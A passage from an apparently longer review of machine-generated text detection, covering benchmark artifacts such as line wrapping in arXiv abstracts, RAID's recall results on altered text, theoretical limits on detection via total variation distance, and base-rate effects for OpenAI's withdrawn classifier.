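*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3.46 million texts in eight languages, uses somewhat newer commercial models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All its human texts date from before 2022. Wu, Liu and colleagues criticise TuringBench and similar benchmarks for their idealised test data, and they add a third label for human texts that a model has polished, expanded or condensed.

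Trained classifiers did best in the ordinary task with two labels. Across eight kinds of test, including tests on unseen generators, domains and languages, a multilingual version of RoBERTa averaged a macro F1 of 0.96, and 0.91 with its threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%. Binoculars averaged 0.68 and 0.54 respectively. The trained classifiers' scores fell more than those of the probability-based detectors when they were tested on a new language. Adding the third label lowered the best average from 0.96 to 0.88.

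## Scientific abstracts that formatting alone can classify

A trained classifier with a near-perfect score may have learned either how machines write or an artifact. Researchers can check whether an artifact would be enough to produce that score by giving a program everything except the writing. The idea comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, programs that saw only the second sentence did much better than chance, so the datasets must have contained clues unrelated to inference.

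Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, applied the idea to ten sets of English scientific texts from six resources. M4 and two competitions that reused its data, SemEval-2024 Task 8 and COLING-2025 Task 1, each supply a set of arXiv abstracts and a set of peer reviews. The other four sets are paper introductions from IDMGSP, computer science abstracts and physics abstracts from GPABench2, and computer science abstracts from CHEAT. In all ten, the generators wrote from a title or prompt rather than reworking a human text.

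### Twenty-seven features and no words

The surface test reduces each text to 27 numbers. They include the length of the text and its sentences, the average length of its words, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits and capitals. Four describe formatting: line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. A logistic regression then learns to separate human from machine texts using only these numbers, which don't record topic or vocabulary.

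Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran the test twice, the second time after normalising the format. Normalising turns every line break and run of spaces into one space, and replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. For comparison, they trained a classifier on counts of words and two-word phrases, which leave out spacing. They also ran Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and a DeBERTa classifier trained on each set. All figures in the table are macro F1 except the AUROC of the four formatting features.

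| Set | Surface test | Surface test, normalised | Formatting features (AUROC) | Word counts | Best of three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 | 0.786 |
| M4 arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.824 |
| COLING arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.868 |
| M4 reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| SemEval reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 | 0.965 |
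| COLING reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 | 0.946 |
| IDMGSP | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| GPABench2 computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| GPABench2 physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 | 0.908 |

On the three arXiv sets, the surface test beats all three detectors, and normalising lowers its score by 0.20 to 0.27. On each of the other seven sets, normalising makes almost no difference and the best detector beats the surface test.

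### Line breaks and double spaces

The human arXiv abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source. Their median line is 76 characters, which fits the old convention of 80-column text. The machine abstracts came straight from the generators as unbroken blocks, with a median line of about 480 characters. In the M4 and SemEval sets, every human abstract contains a double space, but only about 2% of the machine abstracts do. A program that only checks for a double space is therefore about 99% accurate on SemEval's arXiv abstracts.

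The COLING version no longer has the difference in double spaces, but 91% of its human abstracts contain a line break, compared with 26% of the machine ones.

Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) noted in *M4* that repeated line breaks and bullet points in machine texts could help detectors. In the arXiv abstracts, however, the telltale formatting was in the human texts. The M4 team also examined their trained detectors with LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a classification, and concluded that the detectors relied on word use and not on artifacts. Because LIME was used to score words, it would probably miss a detector's reliance on line breaks.

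The same artifact may explain a result in Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features of the COLING data, and the most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. In a sample of 10,000 texts, their best classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) as machine-generated. The flagged human texts had a median of one paragraph, while those it correctly passed had medians of 17 paragraphs and 212 words. The program counted every stretch of text between line breaks as a paragraph, and a 212-word abstract runs to about 17 lines when wrapped at 76 characters, so these paragraphs may just be wrapped lines. Pudasaini and colleagues report an F1 of 0.80 for this classifier, but flagging every text in the sample would have scored 0.77.

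### Detectors that cannot see line breaks

A detector can use line breaks only if its tokeniser, the program that splits a text into tokens, preserves them. DeBERTa's tokeniser discards line breaks and merges runs of spaces, so the classifier receives the same input whether or not an abstract is wrapped. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps both the line breaks and the extra spaces. In a later experiment, Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both encoders on the arXiv sets. RoBERTa scored between 0.995 and 0.997, and DeBERTa between 0.69 and 0.77. RoBERTa matches the surface test on two of these sets and does better on the third. A ranking that mixes the two kinds of tokeniser therefore partly measures which detectors receive the formatting in their input.

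The arXiv abstracts differ in more than format. The word-count classifier, which also cannot see spacing, scores at least 0.88 on all three sets, well above DeBERTa. In the original M4 experiments, XLM-R, a multilingual encoder whose tokeniser also drops line breaks, was at least 99% accurate on ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts, and still 94.5% accurate when Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on only the first 125 characters. Recognising one generator is easier than recognising the four to twelve in these sets, but DeBERTa's low scores are probably due partly to poor training as well as to its tokeniser. Voznyuk and Grabovoy accept that a larger or better-tuned model might have done better.

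### Changing the format and nothing else

The surface test shows that a dataset contains an artifact, but not that any particular detector uses it. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy edited the format of machine texts and watched how three public detectors responded. None of the three had trained on these ten sets. For each set, the procedure was:

1. Score 500 machine texts with the detector.
2. Measure the format of the set's human texts, including their line lengths, double spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.
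3. Strip the format from each machine text and impose the human format. A program checks that every letter and digit is unchanged.
4. Make a placebo copy of each text in the same way, but with the typical format of the set's machine texts.
5. Score both copies and subtract the effect of the placebo from the effect of the human format.

The placebo is necessary because any change in spacing might alter a detector's verdicts. If so, both copies would alter them about equally often, and the difference would be close to zero.

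Voznyuk and Grabovoy calculate two differences. The first is the share of previously caught machine texts that the detector misses with the human format, beyond those it misses with the placebo. The second is the mean drop in the detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all 500 machine texts. The table gives the range over the three arXiv sets.

| Detector | Machine abstracts caught before editing | Correct verdicts reversed | Mean score drop |
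|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 ChatGPT detector | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

On M4's abstracts, for instance, the HC3 detector correctly flagged 183 of the 500 machine texts. Human formatting reversed 58% of those verdicts beyond the placebo's effect, or about 106 (21% of all 500). The mean score drop was 0.27. According to the paper's abstract, re-wrapping reverses 20–27% of correct decisions, but those figures are the score drops. The share of correct decisions reversed is about twice as large.

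The score drop is the safer measure for comparing detectors, because the share of reversals can exaggerate how much a weak detector relies on format. Such a detector may catch mainly the texts whose format is most typical of machines, and these change most when they receive the human format. RADAR, whose developers trained it against a program that paraphrases machine text, shows almost no reliance on format when measured by the score drop. It missed most of the machine abstracts to begin with, so its scores had little room to fall. But the HC3 detector also missed most of them, and its scores fell a lot.

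IDMGSP provides a useful check because its formatting difference is reversed. About 24% of its machine introductions contain line breaks, and none of the human ones do. The effect on the HC3 detector also reversed, with the placebo changing 42% of correct verdicts and the human format only 8%. On CHEAT, where both classes have the same format, there was no clear effect.

The three detectors treat wrapped lines as a sign of a human author, but unwrapping a human text rarely makes them label it machine-generated. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave human texts the machine format, at most 2% of correct verdicts changed. The classifier that Pudasaini and colleagues trained on the COLING data itself mislabeled human texts without line breaks much more often.

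### Training on normalised text

RoBERTa classifiers trained on the arXiv sets averaged 0.33 on the four sets outside the M4 family, no better than giving every text the same label. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the format before training, the average rose to 0.65, a large improvement, although random guessing would score about 0.5. Scores on the arXiv sets themselves fell by about 0.22, where the classifiers could no longer use the number of line breaks.

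The benefit across all ten sets was smaller. RoBERTa's average score on unfamiliar sets rose from 0.66 to 0.69, while its score on familiar ones fell from 0.98 to 0.91. The paper reports that the gap between the two shrank by a third, but most of that reduction came from the lower score on familiar sets. Normalising made no real difference to DeBERTa, as expected, since that model never received the line breaks.

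Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend running the surface test before publishing a dataset, since it is easy to run. Across the ten sets, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the HC3 detector's share of reversed verdicts. The scores did not predict how badly a classifier trained on one set would do on other sets, so a clean result doesn't guarantee that a detector trained on that set will work elsewhere.

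### Differences of style

GPABench2 and CHEAT have no formatting artifact, yet the surface test scores between 0.83 and 0.94 on them and word counts score at least 0.99. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trace the surface result to a difference in average word length, which they consider a real difference of style that a detector may legitimately use. But ChatGPT wrote all the machine abstracts in both sets, and those in GPABench2 came from a small number of prompts. The difference may therefore reflect one chatbot and its instructions as much as machine writing in general.

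It is less clear whether text length counts as formatting. In M4, the human peer reviews have a median of 2,173 words and the machine ones 1,026, and length alone gives an AUROC of 0.78. In IDMGSP, the medians are 423 words for human text and 237 for machine text, and the AUROC is also 0.78. The generators' prompts and output limits could easily have produced these differences, as they may have done in TuringBench. Normalising the format does not remove them.

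Another defect in M4 is that it stores each human arXiv abstract five times, once per generator, so its 15,000 human entries contain only about 3,000 different texts. Keeping all copies of a text together, in either the training or the test data, changed average scores by less than 0.01.

### What the competitions measured

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also compare the surface test with the winners of the two competitions, whose scores they give as 0.975 for SemEval and 0.831 for COLING. This comparison is weak because the surface test was trained and tested on the same kind of abstract, and the competitors' systems were not.

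Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 8*, report that the English test set contained only student essays. The arXiv abstracts appeared only in the training and development data, so relying on their double spaces could mislead competitors but not help them win. The official winning team, Genaios, fed word probabilities from four Llama 2 models into a trained classifier and was 96.9% accurate. The figure of 0.975 matches an unofficial entry. Only 15 of 125 teams beat the organisers' baseline of 88.5%. The best multilingual entry was 96.0% accurate.

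The COLING organisers changed the sources more drastically. In Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025), *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, a RoBERTa baseline was 96.2% accurate on development texts from the same collections as its training data, but 74.9% accurate on the final English test, which had new sources and no arXiv abstracts from M4. Advacheck, the Estonian company where Voznyuk works, won the English contest with a macro F1 of 0.831. The best macro F1 in the multilingual contest was 0.792.

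Advacheck's accuracy was 97% on peer reviews, 90% on essays for an English-language exam, and 48% on MixSet, a collection that includes emails, speeches and machine texts edited to look human. The last-placed team surprised the organisers with the best accuracy on MixSet, 82%. But 83% of the MixSet texts were machine-generated, so a program that flagged every text would have done slightly better. The same team was 54% accurate on the exam essays, 54% of which were machine-generated. It probably flagged nearly every text in both groups.

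### A survey of dataset quality

Voznyuk and Grabovoy had earlier worked on a broader survey, *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024). It covers 18 collections from research papers and competitions, including M4, MAGE, HC3 and the SemEval and COLING data. Each of three detectors classified 1,000 texts from every collection whose language it supported. A multilingual DeBERTa classifier, trained separately on each collection, had an F1 above 0.9 on 15 of the 18. Binoculars' F1 ranged from 0.33 on DAGPap22, a collection of scientific excerpts, to 0.93 on HC3.

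The survey also measures how far edits move the vector that an encoder assigns to a text. One test replaces about 70% of the words with synonyms, and another shuffles 70% of the sentences. If the vectors of human texts move much further than those of machine texts, or the reverse, the collection may be too easy for a detector. A third test estimates the number of independent directions in which a text's token vectors vary. Earlier work had found fewer directions in machine texts, but in eight of the 18 collections the machine texts had more.

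Gritsai and colleagues conclude that every collection fails at least one test and that none allows a reliable evaluation of detectors. HC3 and RuATD, a Russian collection, did worst on the synonym test, and RuATD did worst by far on the sentence-shuffling test. But the survey sets no pass mark, and a difference between human and machine texts on these tests could be a real difference of style. RuATD's median text is under 100 characters, so many of its texts have few sentences to shuffle. None of the tests measures spacing, and Gritsai and colleagues did not report the line breaks that two of the group later found in M4.

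## RAID, altered text and the argument that detection must fail

Few of the benchmarks described so far varied how a generator samples its words, and most left the generated texts unaltered. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) varied the sampling method, the alterations made to the texts, the generator and the kind of writing. It also compared all detectors at the same false positive rate, which was unusual for a shared benchmark at the time.

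### The dataset

Dugan and colleagues started from 14,971 human texts of eight kinds: paper abstracts, book summaries, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven generators wrote their own versions from the titles: GPT-2 XL, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, the chat version of Llama 2, and both the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, MPT-30B and Cohere's model. A base model only continues a text, while a chat version has been trained further to answer requests.

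Each generator wrote one text by always taking the most probable token and another by sampling from its full distribution. The open models did both again with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. The closed models did not offer this setting. This produced 509,014 machine texts.

The team then made copies altered in 11 ways, from small changes in spelling or spacing to rewording by another language model. They assumed that someone trying to evade a detector would have one attempt and no knowledge of it, and they kept most changes sparse enough to go unnoticed. The full dataset has 6,287,820 texts, exactly 12 times the number of unaltered human and machine texts, so it must also include altered copies of the human texts.

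Dugan and colleagues left length uncontrolled because they wanted the texts to resemble real use. Human texts average 379 tokens and GPT-3's average 186. As in TuringBench, a classifier trained on this data could use length as a clue.

### Equal AUROC, different detectors

For each detector, Dugan and colleagues chose the threshold that flagged 5% of RAID's human texts, then measured recall, the share of machine texts flagged, which they call accuracy. A school makes the same kind of choice about a threshold when it limits how many honest students it will accuse.

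Two hypothetical detectors show why AUROC is not enough. Each scores 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts. Detector A gives 600 of the machine texts higher scores than any human text, but cannot distinguish the other 400 from human writing. Detector B gives 600 of the human texts lower scores than any machine text, but cannot distinguish the other 400 from machine writing. Each detector ranks 60% of the human-machine pairs correctly and does no better than chance on the other 40%, so both have an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

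| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Machine texts caught when 10 human texts are flagged (1%) | 604 | 25 |
| Machine texts caught when 400 human texts are flagged (40%) | 760 | 1,000 |

At a 1% false positive rate, A catches its 600 easy texts and four of the others. B can flag only the top fortieth of its mixed group, which contains 10 human and 25 machine texts, so it is useless for accusing anyone. It would be good at clearing people, though, because it can pass 600 human texts without missing any machine texts.

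Some detectors cannot reach a low false positive rate at any threshold. At its strictest usable threshold, the commercial detector ZeroGPT still flagged 16.9% of RAID's human texts. This can happen when a detector gives its maximum score to many human texts, because no threshold can then separate them from the machine texts with the same score.

RAID sets each detector's threshold on the same human texts that it uses for the test, which favors the detectors because a real user has to choose a threshold beforehand. The 5% false positive rate is also an average over eight kinds of writing, and the rate for poems or recipes could be much higher.

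### Results in 2024

Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors without retraining them. Four are commercial: Originality, Winston, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. The table gives the percentage of unaltered machine texts that each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate, except for ZeroGPT, whose false positive rate was 16.9%.

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral | Mistral chat | MPT | All 11 |
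|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 91.7 | 45.2 | 79.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 96.1 | 73.9 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 45.3 | 73.6 |
| Winston | 47.6 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 46.1 | 94.9 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| RADAR | 64.7 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 54.1 | 83.6 | 58.0 | 70.9 |
| GPTZero | 38.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 28.9 | 95.6 | 24.8 | 66.5 |
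| ZeroGPT | 42.4 | 93.2 | 67.1 | 49.3 | 81.4 | 27.3 | 65.5 |
| GLTR | 66.6 | 81.4 | 53.7 | 49.1 | 75.4 | 35.4 | 62.6 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, base | 84.0 | 65.4 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 65.9 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, large | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 47.6 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 56.7 |
| HC3 ChatGPT detector | 36.7 | 66.1 | 30.0 | 17.7 | 69.9 | 17.8 | 44.8 |
| LLMDet | 48.2 | 18.9 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 35.7 | 28.2 | 35.0 |

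Detectors generally caught more text from chat models than from base models. Mistral, MPT and Cohere's model each come in both versions, and across the 12 detectors, the chat version's texts were caught more often in 33 of 36 comparisons. Comparing open models with closed ones is less fair, because half of the texts by Mistral and MPT used the repetition penalty, while none of those by ChatGPT and GPT-4 did.

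The penalty lowered recall by up to 38 points. It pushes a generator towards less expected words, which weakens the pattern that probability-based detectors rely on. MPT's texts have an average perplexity of 14.0 under a small Llama model, compared with 9.1 for human texts. In Dugan and colleagues' figures, machine texts are on average more predictable than human ones under Llama but not under GPT-2 XL, where the machine texts average 23.8 and the human texts 21.2. The paper nevertheless says that machine texts are more predictable to both models.

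Detectors could fail almost completely even within a single kind of writing. Binoculars caught every news article by GPT-4 when GPT-4 always took the most probable token, but only 0.1% of Mistral's when it sampled with the repetition penalty. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 100% to 0% in a similar comparison. Originality's lowest detection rate on news was 14%, and RADAR's was 40%.

The kind of writing mattered just as much for RADAR, which caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews. RADAR did badly on reviews by every generator shown, so the kind of writing seems to have caused the failure, not the generator. Dugan and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, for instance, caught at least 96% of GPT-2's texts in five kinds of writing but only 25% to 42% of GPT-4's.

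### Losses on altered text

Dugan and colleagues published detailed results for six detectors and six of the alterations. Recall fell by more than 10 points in 14 of the 36 combinations, fell by less than 10 points in 17, and rose in the other five. For OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, recall rose from 57% to 73% after another model had reworded the texts, probably because the rewording model dates from the same period as GPT-2 and had similar training data.

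The most damaging alteration lowered recall by an average of 41 points for five of the detectors. Originality, the best on unaltered text, fell from 85% to 9%, while GPTZero fell by only 0.3 points. Because detectors have different weaknesses, Dugan and colleagues expect that someone who does not know which detector will check a text would struggle to choose an alteration.

Altering text still lowers detectors' scores in tests with newer generators and more languages. In DETECTRL-X, the eight-language benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that the two best trained classifiers had a macro F1 above 0.999 on unaltered texts from familiar sources. Rewording the texts lowered their scores to 0.77 and 0.73, while scattered character changes lowered them by only about 0.02. Binoculars' score fell from 0.76 to 0.53 on reworded text and to 0.46 on text with changed characters.

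Training on altered text recovers much of the loss. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports on a competition that let developers train on all of RAID's generators, subjects and alterations. Nine teams entered 23 detectors. The two best teams came from Pangram, which sells a detector, and the defence contractor Leidos. They caught 99.3% of unaltered machine texts and 97.7% of altered ones at a 5% false positive rate. The best ready-made detector of 2024 had caught 85% of the unaltered texts. But the competition did not test unseen generators or subjects, on which trained classifiers had lost accuracy in OpenTuringBench and similar tests.

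Some of the winning scores may also come from artifacts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy note that Dugan and colleagues found numbered lists in the machine-written recipes and regularly spaced line breaks in RAID, and judged their effect small. But that judgement was about ready-made detectors, and a classifier trained on RAID has a much better chance of learning such clues.

### The leaderboard since 2024

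RAID has a public leaderboard that separates detectors trained on its data from the rest, though it relies on developers to report whether they trained on it. A tenth of the dataset has no public labels and serves as the test set. RAID's repository now describes over 10 million texts, after the addition of Czech and German news and Python code. It still lists the original 11 generators, so a high rank is evidence about detecting text from models from early 2024 or before.

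Companies use the leaderboard in their advertising. Trinka (2026) announced in July that its detector ranked first for academic text, including altered text, and Grammarly also says it ranked first. Both claims could be true, since Trinka's covers only academic text.

Dugan and colleagues had warned that developers would tailor their detectors to whatever a public benchmark measures, so that reported accuracy would again be too high. They opposed any use of detectors to discipline people, at least until the field adopted better standards of evaluation.

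### A ceiling on every detector

The failures in RAID are those of particular detectors, and a better one might avoid them. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, looked for a limit on all detectors, including future ones.

The limit depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. Let H(s) be the probability that a human text is s, and M(s) the probability that a machine text is s. The total variation distance between the two is

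TV = ½ Σ |M(s) − H(s)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if people and machines write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that M and H give to any one set of texts.

Suppose a language has only four sentences. People write each of them 25% of the time, while a machine writes the first 35% of the time, the second and third 25% each, and the fourth 15%. The differences are 0.10, 0, 0 and 0.10, and TV is half their sum, or 0.10. A detector that flags the first sentence catches 35% of machine texts and wrongly flags 25% of human ones. The gap between those rates is also 0.10, and flagging any other set of sentences would not make it larger.

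This observation leads directly to the theorem. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its recall is the probability that M gives to the set, and its false positive rate is the probability that H gives to it. Therefore

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

On a graph of recall against the false positive rate, the detector's curve can never rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The part of the unit square above this line is a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are 1 − TV. Its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and AUROC is the area under the curve, so

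AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

With TV at 0.1, the ceiling is 1 − 0.81/2 = 0.595, not much better than guessing.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is a stricter test than the AUROC column. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a plagiarism detector should catch over 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of human ones. That requires a distance of at least 0.89.

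They also show that no lower ceiling holds in all cases. For any given distribution of human texts, they construct a machine whose output can be detected exactly as well as the ceiling allows. With probability TV, the machine writes something no person would write. Otherwise it copies human writing but avoids the texts people write most often. A detector that flags the rarest human texts first then reaches the ceiling. For most pairs of human and machine distributions, even the best detector falls short of it. In the four-sentence language, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.575, and at a 1% false positive rate it catches only 1.4% of machine texts instead of the permitted 11%.

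### More text, more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that detection is impossible when the distance is small. Their example is a social media account, where an investigator can read hundreds of posts instead of one. The additional posts may make it easy to distinguish two sources that are hard to distinguish using a single post.

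They compare the probabilities that the human and machine distributions give to a whole collection of n independent texts. As n grows, the distance between the distributions of collections approaches 1:

TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−nC)

C is the Chernoff information, a measure of how different the two distributions are. It is above zero unless they are identical. Replacing TV with TVₙ in the theorem gives a ceiling that rises towards 1.

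In the four-sentence language, an investigator can reach an AUROC of about 0.74 with 10 independent sentences from one source, about 0.93 with 50, and about 0.98 with 100. At a 1% false positive rate, recall is about 70% with 100 sentences, compared with 1.4% with one.

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of texts needed for an AUROC of a grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − a))

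so halving the distance requires four times as many texts. This applies to the hardest cases. If a machine wrote something that no person would write in one text out of ten, an investigator would have a 90% chance of seeing an example within 22 texts.

The calculation assumes that the texts in the collection are independent and all come from the same source, and that the best possible detector knows both distributions. Chakraborty and colleagues relax the independence assumption in a second theorem, in which groups of sentences on one topic depend on each other. The required number then rises with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence, because related sentences partly repeat the same evidence.

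Their experiments are less convincing than the theory. They estimated the best possible AUROC from the frequencies of word sequences in 500 human and 500 GPT-2 passages per dataset. The estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But a six-word sequence seldom occurs twice in such a small sample, so two sets of human passages would also have looked very different from each other.

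In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If its scores were normally distributed, a second independent text would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81. The larger jump could have come from passages that appeared in both training and test pairs.

Tests of ready-made detectors on texts of different lengths give better evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues found that AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as texts grew longer. Rewording the texts lowered performance by about 15%, but detectors still did better on longer ones. In DETECTRL-X, the better classifier's macro F1 rose from 0.96 at 64 tokens to almost 1 at 512. With a third label for human texts revised by a model, its score rose from 0.66 to 0.97.

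Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the extra texts are often unavailable. A teacher can't reasonably ask a student for several essays per assignment, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts. Sentences within one document also depend on each other. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) agrees with Chakraborty and colleagues, arguing that a limit calculated without considering the length or number of texts is too pessimistic.

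The two theorems do not contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling applies to whatever a detector receives, whether that is a sentence, an essay or ten essays, and the distance between human and machine text is different for each. It may be 0.1 for sentences and 0.9 for essays. A teacher with one essay can already use all its sentences as evidence, but cannot get more by waiting.

### Measuring the distance

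The theorem does not give a value for TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better language models reduce it, and they offer two experiments as evidence. In the first, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-token sequences, for which TV can be calculated exactly. The larger ones matched the language more closely.

The second experiment compared the four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text OpenAI used to train them. There are far too many possible texts to calculate the distance directly, so the team sorted all tokens into five groups and replaced each token with its group. The estimated distance was smaller for larger models at every sequence length. But grouping tokens can hide differences and can't create them, so the true distances may be much larger and may not follow the same trend.

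Both experiments used models trained only to predict text. The chatbots that students use are also trained to give answers that people like, which is a different aim from writing as people do. In RAID, 33 of 36 results suggest that this further training makes their text easier to recognise.

No one seems to have directly estimated this distance for a model released in 2025 or 2026. But the inequality behind the theorem implies that it is at least the share of machine texts a detector catches minus the share of human texts it wrongly flags. On RAID, Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and flagged 5% of human texts, so the distance between those two sets of texts must be at least 0.946.

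A poor result gives no such information, because the detector may have missed a real difference. The best ready-made detector caught 58% of MPT's texts, which puts the minimum distance at only 0.53. MPT generated about 12% of RAID's machine texts, and the competition winners later missed 0.7% of all machine texts. Even if every text they missed came from MPT, they caught about 94% of MPT's texts, which raises the minimum to 0.89. The low recall in 2024 was therefore due to the detectors, not to MPT's writing being close to human writing.

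The best results on RAID imply a distance of at least 0.94 for both GPT-2 XL and GPT-4. Since no distance can exceed 1, the distance shrank by at most about 0.06 between the 2019 model and the 2023 one. Wu and colleagues report scores above 0.999 on familiar sources for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Max, which imply distances above 0.99. At such distances, the theorem still allows near-perfect detection.

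These minimums describe collections of texts, including any artifacts in them. The double spaces in SemEval's human arXiv abstracts alone make the distance there at least 0.98, whatever the style of writing. The minimums also apply to unaltered texts from a fixed set of prompts. Asking a model to imitate a particular writer, or rewriting its output, produces a different distribution with its own distance from human text. An evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, found that machine-written summaries increasingly resemble human ones, although detectors remain reasonably effective. Most of the detectors failed to identify text from certain generators, but some recognised text from almost every generator.

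TV can also overstate how well a practical detector could do. A generator's random choices come from a formula that starts from a secret number, so in principle someone could check whether a text is among the relatively few that the formula can produce. TV would then be almost 1 even for a perfect imitation of human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues address this problem by counting only differences that a computer could find in a reasonable time. If the formula is secure, the ceiling then returns to nearly its original value.

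The theorem limits detectors more when H describes one group of writers instead of everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a single model is unlikely to match all writers because people vary so much. It may still come close to some of them. Suppose the distance between a model's essays and those of one group is 0.3, and a detector catches 90% of the model's essays. By the same inequality, the detector must wrongly flag at least 60% of that group's essays, even if its false positive rate for the whole population is 1%.

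## OpenAI's withdrawn classifier and the essays of non-native writers

The 60% in that example is hypothetical, but in 2023 a team at Stanford University found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of essays by learners of English. OpenAI offered its own detector at the time and withdrew it a few months later because of its low accuracy.

### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI released its AI Text Classifier on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, warned that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes", according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the machine texts and 9% of the human texts "likely AI-written".

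To train the classifier, OpenAI collected texts that it believed people had written, split each into a prompt and a response, and had various language models respond to the same prompts. The classifier learned from the paired responses. Because both responses in a pair had the same topic, it could not rely on topic alone to tell them apart.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the classifier's AUROC was 0.97 on OpenAI's validation set but 0.66 on the challenge set. A classifier that OpenAI used for comparison fell from 0.95 to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

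OpenAI advised users not to base decisions mainly on the classifier. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English, and could be extremely confident in a wrong answer on text unlike its training data. It also could not classify very predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

The classifier did better on ordinary ChatGPT answers than on the challenge set. The review *AI for scientific integrity* describes a 2023 study of questions from 32 university courses, in which OpenAI's classifier missed 49% of ChatGPT's answers and GPTZero missed 32%. After an automatic paraphraser reworded the answers, they missed 98% and 95%. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy", and has not released a new version.

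### How many flags are false

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through OpenAI's classifier, and a machine wrote 100 of them. At the published rates, the classifier flags 26 of those 100, along with 81 (9%) of the 900 that students wrote themselves. Students therefore wrote about 76% of the 107 flagged essays.

It is easy to confuse this result with the false positive rate. An honest student has a 9% chance of getting a flag, but a student with a flag has a 76% chance of being honest. Bayes' rule connects the two:

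P(machine | flag) = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of essays that are machine-written), r is recall and f is the false positive rate. For the school, the formula gives 0.026 / (0.026 + 0.081), or 0.24. The table shows the results for other base rates and for a false positive rate of 0.1%, with recall fixed at 26%.

| Base rate | Flags that are correct, f = 9% | Flags that are correct, f = 0.1% |
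|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 24% | 97% |
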